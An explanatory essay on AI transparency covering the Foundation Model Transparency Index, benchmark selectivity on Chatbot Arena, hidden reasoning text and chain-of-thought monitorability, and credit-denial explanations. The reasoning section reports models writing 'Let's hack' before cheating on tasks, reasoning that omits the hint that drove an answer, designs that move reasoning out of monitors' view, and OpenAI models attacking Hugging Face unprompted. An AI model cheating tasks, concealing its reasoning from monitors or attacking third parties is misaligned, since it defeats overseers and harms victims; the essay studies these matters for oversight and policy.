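Customer pressure is one likely reason, and IBM's conduct fits it. IBM Research explains in *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* that the company indemnifies customers of its AI platform against copyright claims arising from its models. This is a limited form of the warranty that Grossman analysed. A company that pays for copyright claims has good reason to check its training data, and it then has less to hide.

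However, the top-scoring companies also have less to lose by disclosing. IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer estimates $7 million to $8 million for its own. Rivals would gain more from the methods behind the largest models, and Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computation for the models thought to have used the most. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses but scored 39, close to Google's 41. With only four companies in the group, we can't tell from the index how much of the lead comes from the type of customer and how much from having less to lose.

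Business customers may not want public disclosure either, since a company can answer their questions privately. In 2024, some companies told the researchers that they were considerably more open with customers than with the public. One company that declined to take part in 2025 argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other companies.

### The large developers in the middle

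Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. They scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to seek a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

The companies' record only weakly supports the idea that they try to avoid low ranks. Among the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Meta fell to ninth of 13, one point below DeepSeek, even though it wrote its own report and so knew what the researchers were looking for.

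Middling scores can arise even if companies don't care about their rank, because some information is easier to disclose than other information. Anthropic earned at most three of the 34 upstream points, so it must have earned at least 43 of the other 66. Large developers have the staff to write usage policies, rules for their models' behaviour and advice for customers. Each of these can earn points, and developers have legal and commercial reasons to publish them regardless of the index. Information about training data and computing power is more sensitive. A company that withholds it but publishes the policies, rules and advice will finish near the middle.

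The reasons companies give for withholding information fit this account. For 27 indicators, Anthropic stated that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive position. Google was more specific, saying that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material and that it had no industry standard for reporting environmental effects. Both companies did disclose how they protect their model weights from theft, so security concerns do not prevent all disclosure.

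IBM evidently does see value in a high rank. Its research division publicised the score of 95 and the 23-point lead over Writer, and described transparency as one of the model's selling points from the beginning. IBM also cited the record score when promoting its recognition by Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* mentioned the first place again while announcing that IBM had released information about its Granite 4.0 models and their data in machine-readable form. None of this proves that the score won customers. A company with a small, inexpensive model has more reason to compete on documentation than one that can advertise the highest benchmark results.

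Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the researchers look for and stay in business. But IBM and OpenAI face different customers, costs and legal risks, so we would also expect scores to vary widely if companies were responding to their own incentives.

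### Train-test overlap

None of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition adequately disclosed its train-test overlap. An indicator introduced that year requires a developer to measure the overlap and publish the result. IBM and AI21 Labs did not earn the point either, although they were the only two companies that published the code and prompts for repeating their tests.

Trade secrecy does not explain this well. A developer has its training data and can usually obtain the test questions, so it can search for matches and publish the percentage of questions that match without naming any data source. Reworded or translated questions are harder to find, so the figure would be an estimate, but the researchers accept estimates for energy and computing power. Their sample answer to another indicator lists removing train-test overlap as a step in preparing data.

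The greater risk for the developer is that a high overlap would make a good score less impressive. The developer also gains little from reporting a low overlap while buyers accept rivals' scores without asking about theirs.

### Criticisms of the index

A company with poor practices can still score well if it publishes a great deal about them. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, and they warn that companies can use transparency to deflect scrutiny or treat it as a game. There are some signs that companies tailor their answers to the index. Almost all of IBM's 2025 answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers, though many also contain precise figures that no other company gave. The researchers have responded to unhelpful answers mainly by making the indicators stricter.

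Equal weighting is a more serious problem. All 13 companies earned a point for publishing a log of changes to their model, but only four earned the point for testing risks before release and reporting the results at launch. The two points count the same towards the total. Because the researchers publish the individual answers and scores, a reader who cares mainly about safety can ignore the total and compare companies on the safety indicators alone.

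Scorers can judge whether an answer is specific, but they often cannot check whether it is true. For example, no outsider can measure how much computation IBM used. IBM told the researchers that it had acquired no new human-generated data for its model, but IBM Research describes hiring outside firms to supply human-written examples for training and safety work. The two statements may concern different models or periods, but readers of the index cannot find out whether they do.

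A company's choice of model can affect its score too. In 2024 each developer chose its own flagship model, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some might have picked the one they had documented best. The 2025 edition lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3, but the company's computation and energy figures cover the earlier Granite 3.0.

Some of the researchers have disclosed ties to the industry. Shayne Longpre worked in 2023 on projects affiliated with BigCode, whose joint entry with Hugging Face and ServiceNow scored highest in 2024. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which the index has not scored. Wan and colleagues say that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores. Having two people score independently and publishing the answers provides some protection against bias.

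Wan and colleagues published the 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but the researchers had not released a fourth edition by early December. They expect it to show more disclosure about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data. Public information still appears limited. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

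Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, a review of 13 organisations, observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly involve private disclosure. The index doesn't count such disclosure, so a company's score could fall even as it told regulators more.

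## Chatbot Arena and the selective reporting of benchmark scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on what they publish, but the rankings that developers advertise mostly measure performance. One of the best known comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare AI models and vote for the answers they prefer. University researchers launched it in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. In April 2025, Meta promoted a new model with an Arena score earned by a different version. Researchers then reported that several large developers had been testing many versions privately and could choose which score to publish.

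### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. This method suits open-ended requests, such as for advice or a short story, that have no answer key. Because visitors write new requests every day, developers should also find it harder to train on the questions in advance.

The Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that met weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, β. The probability that model i beats model j is

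P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the Arena finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts them into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, where R is a model's rating, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A model rated 1300 should beat one rated 1200 in 64% of votes, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4% of votes, an advantage visitors would hardly notice. The Arena also calculates a margin of error for each rating, and models with overlapping margins can share a rank.

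### Why a high rank is valuable

Singh and colleagues describe the Arena as the standard way to compare generative AI models and say it greatly influences the media, the industry and academic research. Developers compete closely for first place, which went to a Google model on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Google model on 21 November. Developing a model takes much longer than a week, so Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were testing several versions at the same time.

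The Arena has also become a valuable business. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reported in June that the Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). A company that sells evaluations needs buyers to trust its rankings, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with any developers that pay for its tests.

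### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released the models Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on the Arena. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta made Maverick available for anyone to download, but not the experimental version that earned this score.

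After users raised questions, the Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Arena then tested the downloadable version. AINews reported that this version did worse than several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

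Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. It had labelled the version "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the Arena did not specifically forbid developers to test customised models. What Meta wrote about the score was accurate, but it did not explain that the score didn't apply to the model people could download, so a reader could easily conclude that the downloadable Maverick had scored 1417.

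### Private tests on the Arena

Singh and colleagues published their study later the same month. They had records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena's public data leaves out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private models from university labs.

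These counts are estimates, because a model may name the wrong company. The three months also happened to include Meta's preparations for a launch. The study has a conflict of interest as well. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena, and they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

Developers could withdraw any version they did not want to publish. Singh and colleagues objected that this let a few favoured companies report the best of many scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any favouritism. It pointed out that the Arena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. However, LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy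 that all developers could test several versions, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the Arena showed visitors open models, mainly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena gave the share as 40.9% and criticised Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9%, which covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues separately attribute 29.7% of the data to open-weight models, which brings their total to 38.6%.

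### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions of a model. Each version's score is its true strength plus a random error, because only a limited number of visitors have voted. The version with the highest score is the one whose error raised its score the most. Singh and colleagues prove that the highest of two or more such scores is, on average, higher than the true strength.

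The size of the gain depends on the number of versions and votes. If a model faces equally strong opponents and nobody declares a tie, the standard error of its share of wins after v votes is 0.5/√v. In an even contest, each rating point changes the probability of winning by about 0.00144, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√v. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best score exceeds the true strength by these amounts on average:

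| Equally good versions tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's own simulation produced a similar gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. Ties probably explain some of the difference because they make scores vary less.

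Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulation, but their two figures, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20, are hard to reconcile. Luck alone could not produce either gain. For the best of 20 equally good versions to score 50 points too high, the standard error would have to be about 27 points, more than twice what 1,000 votes should give. The simulated versions presumably also differed in true strength.

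LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes these two effects. It argues that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's purpose, while the effect of luck disappears as new visitors vote. If the versions' true strengths had a standard deviation of 24 points and the random error had one of 11, the highest-scoring of 20 versions would score about 49 points above the average version, but only about 9 of those points would be due to luck.

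LMArena is therefore probably right that luck adds much less than Singh and colleagues suggested. But the other 40 points come from being better at winning votes from the Arena's visitors, which may not help a buyer with different needs. The experimental Llama 4 seems to have had this kind of advantage, which people who downloaded Maverick did not get.

Singh and colleagues also entered the same model on the Arena twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within normal statistical error, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models without improving its own.

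### Training on the Arena's requests

Developers whose models appear often on the Arena also see more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Of the requests that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so even a benchmark with new questions every day can have some overlap between training and test data. No company in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed such overlap.

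To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests from the Arena, using another AI model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively).

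The experiment shows that a developer can greatly improve a model's results on one kind of request without making the model more knowledgeable. LMArena fairly objected that the model's Arena score might not rise by as much, because ArenaHard uses no human votes.

### One model with five accurate scores

A score also depends on how many tries a model gets and whether it has to succeed once or every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times.

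If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%. The probability that all four tries are correct is only 5/15, or 33%, while the probability that at least one is correct is 100%.

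Kelly and colleagues' results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon show how far such choices can change a published score.

| What counts as success | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 16 tries, four at each question in a group | High | 100% |
| A correct answer on a single try | High | 95.6% |
| Four correct answers in four tries at one question | High | 93.8% |
| All 16 answers correct across a group | High | 80.5% |
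| All 16 answers correct across a group | Low | 63.1% |

A developer could publish any of these figures truthfully. A buyer who sees 100% and then uses the model at low effort to save money may be disappointed.

Single-try scores can also make models look more alike than they are. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, but when all 16 answers had to be correct, they scored 92.4% and 63.0%. The five best models each scored at least 95% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Consistency matters most to businesses that want to run a task thousands of times without checking the results.

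Scores also depend on how testers count failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of tries, and Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures. Counting them as correct would have raised its score for all 16 answers from 63.0% to 67.4%. Readers can allow for this only if the tester reports the number of refusals.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They also work for Google, and a Google model graded the answers. However, OpenAI's model came first, and when an Anthropic model checked the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible.

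### What has changed since 2025

The Arena has made several changes since these disputes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in September 2025 it began to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. These new votes reduce the effect of luck. If luck adds 22 points to a score based on 1,000 votes, only about 2 of those points remain after the Arena adds 9,000 new votes.

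The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the problem Llama 4 exposed. The leaderboard includes only models that the public can use or soon will. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it will not stop. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, while the Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired.

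Another change concerns system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The 30 April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose the system prompt for a public model's test. The current version does not mention this option.

Developers can still test several versions privately and can withdraw a version before its rating has settled. Arena sends the results only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The current policy does neither, and it does not promise to publish how many versions a developer tested. Buyers therefore cannot adjust for the missing results as Milgrom's buyer does.

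Standards for reporting other benchmark results are still largely voluntary. *EvalCards*, for example, proposes a common reporting format. Kelly and colleagues' paper is a good example of fuller reporting because it gives the number of tries, the reasoning effort, margins of error, the grading instructions and the number of refusals. They published 112 questions and kept 432 private so that developers could not train on them. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes or bias, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about relying on evaluators that hide part of their process.

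### Disclosures that would let a reader discount a score

The number of versions tested would be one of the most useful and least burdensome disclosures. If a developer revealed that a score of 1417 was the best of 27, with about 1,000 votes for each version, a reader could subtract up to 22 points for luck, but less if some versions really were better than others. The developer and the Arena already know the number, and rivals would learn little from it. Publishing every version's score could hurt the developer more, because it might reveal how well unreleased models perform.

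A developer also loses almost nothing by naming the exact model version it tested and the reasoning effort it used. It may want to keep its prompts and tools secret, but it can still state whether it gave rival models the same ones.

Repeating a test costs little when the questions are short. Six tries at 544 questions produce 3,264 answers. Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852 reasoning tokens per answer in Kelly and colleagues' test. At that rate, the 3,264 answers would use about 32 million reasoning tokens, which would cost about $320 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. Tests in which an agent works for hours on each task cost far more to repeat, so developers might repeat only a sample of the tasks.

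Measuring train-test overlap takes computing power and staff time, and if only one developer reports it, that developer's model may look worse than rival models with just as much overlap. A leaderboard can remove that disadvantage by requiring the figure from every developer it lists, just as Arena now requires every developer that seeks an early score to confirm which model it will release.

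## Hidden reasoning text in frontier models

Most frontier models write reasoning text before they answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic now hide most of it from their customers. The text can help a customer find out why an agent went wrong, or a tester see whether a model worked out a benchmark answer or had memorized it. It can also help a rival build its own model.

### Why models write before they answer

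A model produces each word, or part of a word, in one pass through its layers, and it can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in a single pass. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares reasoning text to a scratchpad. The model writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input for the next pass. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before adding them to get 408.

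*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why this text can be informative. Models cannot finish hard tasks without writing down some of their reasoning, and they often write it down on easier tasks too. Developers also mostly reward reasoning models for their final answers, not for how the reasoning reads, so the text may contain things that training discourages in answers. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before cheating on a task.

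The text still gives only a partial view of a model's reasoning, because some of it can happen in the numbers the model computes during each pass, which readers don't see. Even so, Korbak and colleagues note that reading the text can help developers notice when a test result is misleading, perhaps because the model memorised the answers or recognised that it was being tested. Customers who see only the answers cannot make these checks.

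### OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics contest for American high-school students with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published o1's reasoning text for a few chosen problems, but otherwise chose to show users only a summary written by a model.

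OpenAI wanted to be able to read o1's reasoning text for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the model to make that text follow company policy or please users. Without such training, the text might be objectionable, so OpenAI did not want to show it to users. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the text. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding it had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by training o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the text in its answers.

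The argument about monitoring has some merit. Korbak and colleagues, many of whom work for OpenAI's competitors or for independent organisations, also warn that showing the text to users could pressure developers to make it look safe, which might make it reveal less. They don't recommend for or against showing it. But this risk is mainly a reason not to train a model to change how its reasoning text reads, and a developer could still show auditors text that hasn't been trained this way. Customers also had a practical reason to object, because they were paying for reasoning text they never saw. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

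### Distillation

The competitive concern is mainly distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A company sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce the responses. The student can learn little from a final answer such as "408", but the full working shows it how to break up a problem, check a step and recover from a mistake. DeepSeek used distillation to train smaller models on the output of its own R1 model. A rival that distills a model without permission gets some of the benefit of expensive training for little more than the price of the answers.

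The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning text as a prime target for distillation and warns that a model copied this way may lack the original's safeguards. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have documented large-scale distillation by named Chinese organisations, and Google has documented similar activity without naming anyone. Disclosing reasoning text harms a developer's competitive position unusually directly, because rivals can use the text itself to copy the model.

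OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents protecting exact reasoning text as a safety measure. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those trained on the exact text did better than those trained on summaries. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but it is to be expected if summaries leave out useful detail. Customers lose that detail too, and O'Shei objects that they need the text to notice when an agent starts to go wrong, before it does damage.

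Developers could rewrite the reasoning text instead of hiding it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) studied ways to do this so that models trained on the text learn less from it or carry a detectable mark. But customers would then be reading an altered text, which has some of the drawbacks of a summary.

### What customers can see in 2026

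Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning than OpenAI did. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide for people who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning text, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic says summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". According to its current documentation, customers never see the raw text, and some models show no reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary.

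*Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of what developers expose, found that OpenAI's hosted reasoning models also return only summaries. Google shows the full text in a web console to people building on its models, but does not return it to software that calls those models directly. OpenAI lets people read the full reasoning text of gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how other companies can return that text to their users, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer it for now.

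| Model or service | What a customer receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | A summary |
| Anthropic's Claude models | A summary or nothing, plus an encrypted copy of the full text to send back with later requests |
| Google's models on its Vertex AI service | The full text in a web console, but only a coded signature through the programming interface |
| gpt-oss on the customer's own computers | The full text |

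Anthropic charges for the full reasoning text, even when the customer receives only a summary. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and the customer receives a summary of 500, the customer pays for all 10,000 and has to trust the company's count.

### When the text omits what drove the answer

Even a model's full reasoning text may not give the real reason for its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Texts that left out the hint were longer on average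 than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

A reader of Claude's full text would therefore have missed the hint's influence about three times out of four. But a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the result is weaker evidence about long tasks, for which the model needs the text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness tests in general.

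A summary makes the problem worse because, when it doesn't mention a hint, the customer cannot tell whether the hint was missing from the model's reasoning or only from the summary.

### How training changes the text

A developer can make reasoning text less informative without intending to. Korbak and colleagues explain that training that rewards only correct answers does not reward clear English, so a large amount of it may produce text that people cannot follow. If a developer rewards short or inoffensive reasoning, the text may remain clear but no longer reflect how the model reached its answer. Training applied only to the answers can also change the reasoning text, since the same weights produce both.

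OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded reasoning text while training some of its models. Outsiders could assess the accident only because OpenAI disclosed it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's evidence that the grading had done little harm. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

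A change in a model's design can move reasoning out of the text. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved its new Astra model with recurrent depth, a technique that reveals less of the model's thinking. It runs a calculation through the same layers several times before the model writes its next word. Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that this can considerably reduce the computing power each request needs, but that part of the reasoning no longer appears in words. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited their use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

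### What readable reasoning costs

DeepSeek's R1 model tended to mix languages in its reasoning text, so the company added a reward for keeping to one language to make the text more readable. To isolate the reward's effect, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, trained with and without it. The model trained with the reward kept to one language, while the other mixed languages more and more as training went on. Performance with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

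Reasoning text in a single language can still leave things out, so researchers also study monitorability, or how well someone can detect what a model is doing, for example by reading that text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between monitorability and ability in small models. In one case, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks.

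A developer can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by spending more on computing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found that longer reasoning texts were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that writes little with a smaller one that writes more, and get similar results with more informative text. If the large model writes 1,000 tokens per task at $10 per million and the small one writes 5,000 at $4 per million, each task would cost 2 cents instead of 1.

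In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that were better at predicting ordinary text, the basic aim of pretraining, could also do more without writing their reasoning down. Some design changes had the same effect. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects monitoring through reasoning text to become harder as models improve. If so, a developer that avoids techniques like recurrent depth will slow the decline in monitorability but not prevent it.

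*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Training models explicitly for monitorability improved it, even in models whose reasoning text had become less informative. It is not yet clear how much of the gain would survive further training. None of these experiments establishes how many benchmark points a frontier developer would lose by keeping its models' reasoning readable.

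### Who pays and who benefits

As with other kinds of transparency, the burden of keeping reasoning text readable falls on the developer, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning text was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. Hugging Face and other potential victims benefit from such an investigation.

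In the earlier example, informative reasoning text cost an extra cent per task. Suppose it saves the developer 0.4 cents by making faults easier to find, and saves customers and the public 1.2 cents. The text is worth 1.6 cents in total, but the developer loses 0.6 cents by providing it. Charging customers 0.7 cents more would cover the loss. However, customers who see only summaries cannot check whether the full text is informative, so they have little reason to pay the extra.

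Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that chooses a cheaper but less readable design can lower its prices or spend the savings on raising its scores. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

### Reporting readability in system cards

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers test how monitorable their models are and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards. A developer that releases a model with a less monitorable design should also record that decision in the card. Rivals cannot train a model on a monitorability score, so the risk of distillation does not justify withholding one.

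OpenAI has followed this advice, though this has hurt its reputation somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Astra's lower monitorability compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important facts about the release. The Stack reported the disclosure under the headline *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Anthropic had reported a faithfulness test in its 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reporting is becoming less voluntary in Europe. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 recommendation into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

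Reporting need not take much work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, provides a prompt that any capable model can use to rate whether people could follow a reasoning text and whether the text covers the reasoning behind the answer. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all frontier developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' ability to work without reasoning text changes as pretraining improves.

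Outside testers can check what developers report. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from those tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

One objection to standard reporting is that researchers disagree on what to measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some define legibility by whether a person can follow the text, and others by how well a weaker model can use it to reject bad answers. Developers could choose whichever definition favours their model. A high score for clarity could also mislead readers, since a clear text may still omit the hint that determined the answer. And if buyers began to favour models with high scores, developers might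 train models to write reasoning that looks good, the same danger Korbak and colleagues see in showing the reasoning to users.

As with train-test overlap, a developer that reports a bad result may look worse than a rival that reports nothing, unless every developer has to report. But a rule that banned any decline in monitorability could do harm. Korbak and colleagues think that training the reasoning text directly might sometimes make a model behave much better while making it slightly less monitorable, and that a developer could reasonably accept that tradeoff.

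## Credit scoring, where lenders must give reasons

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give people reasons for refusing them credit, however complicated the lender's model is. Lenders also compete to predict accurately who will repay, because better predictions mean fewer bad loans. AI developers similarly compete on benchmark scores, because higher scores attract more customers.

### The duty to explain a refusal

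The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons when they deny credit. According to the legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, applicants benefit from learning the reason, such as a recent change of job. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, adds in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they must explain their decisions, and that applicants who know the reason can correct a mistake.

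The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out Regulation B's detailed rules, with official commentary. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, so it cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The commentary doesn't require a particular number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

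The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence," for example, without saying that the residence was too short. But it must include a principal reason even if that reason would seem odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

This disclosure is much narrower than a system card. It goes to one person and concerns one decision, and the lender can keep its scoring formula and error rate secret. The disclosure therefore does little to help competitors, who would need a very large number of notices to reconstruct the formula.

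### Reasons from a simple score

Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 60, and an applicant scores 52. The commentary accepts two ways for the lender to choose the reasons it gives for the denial. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | This applicant | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
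|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 28 | 27 | 34 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Recent applications for credit | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 52 | 61 | 70 |

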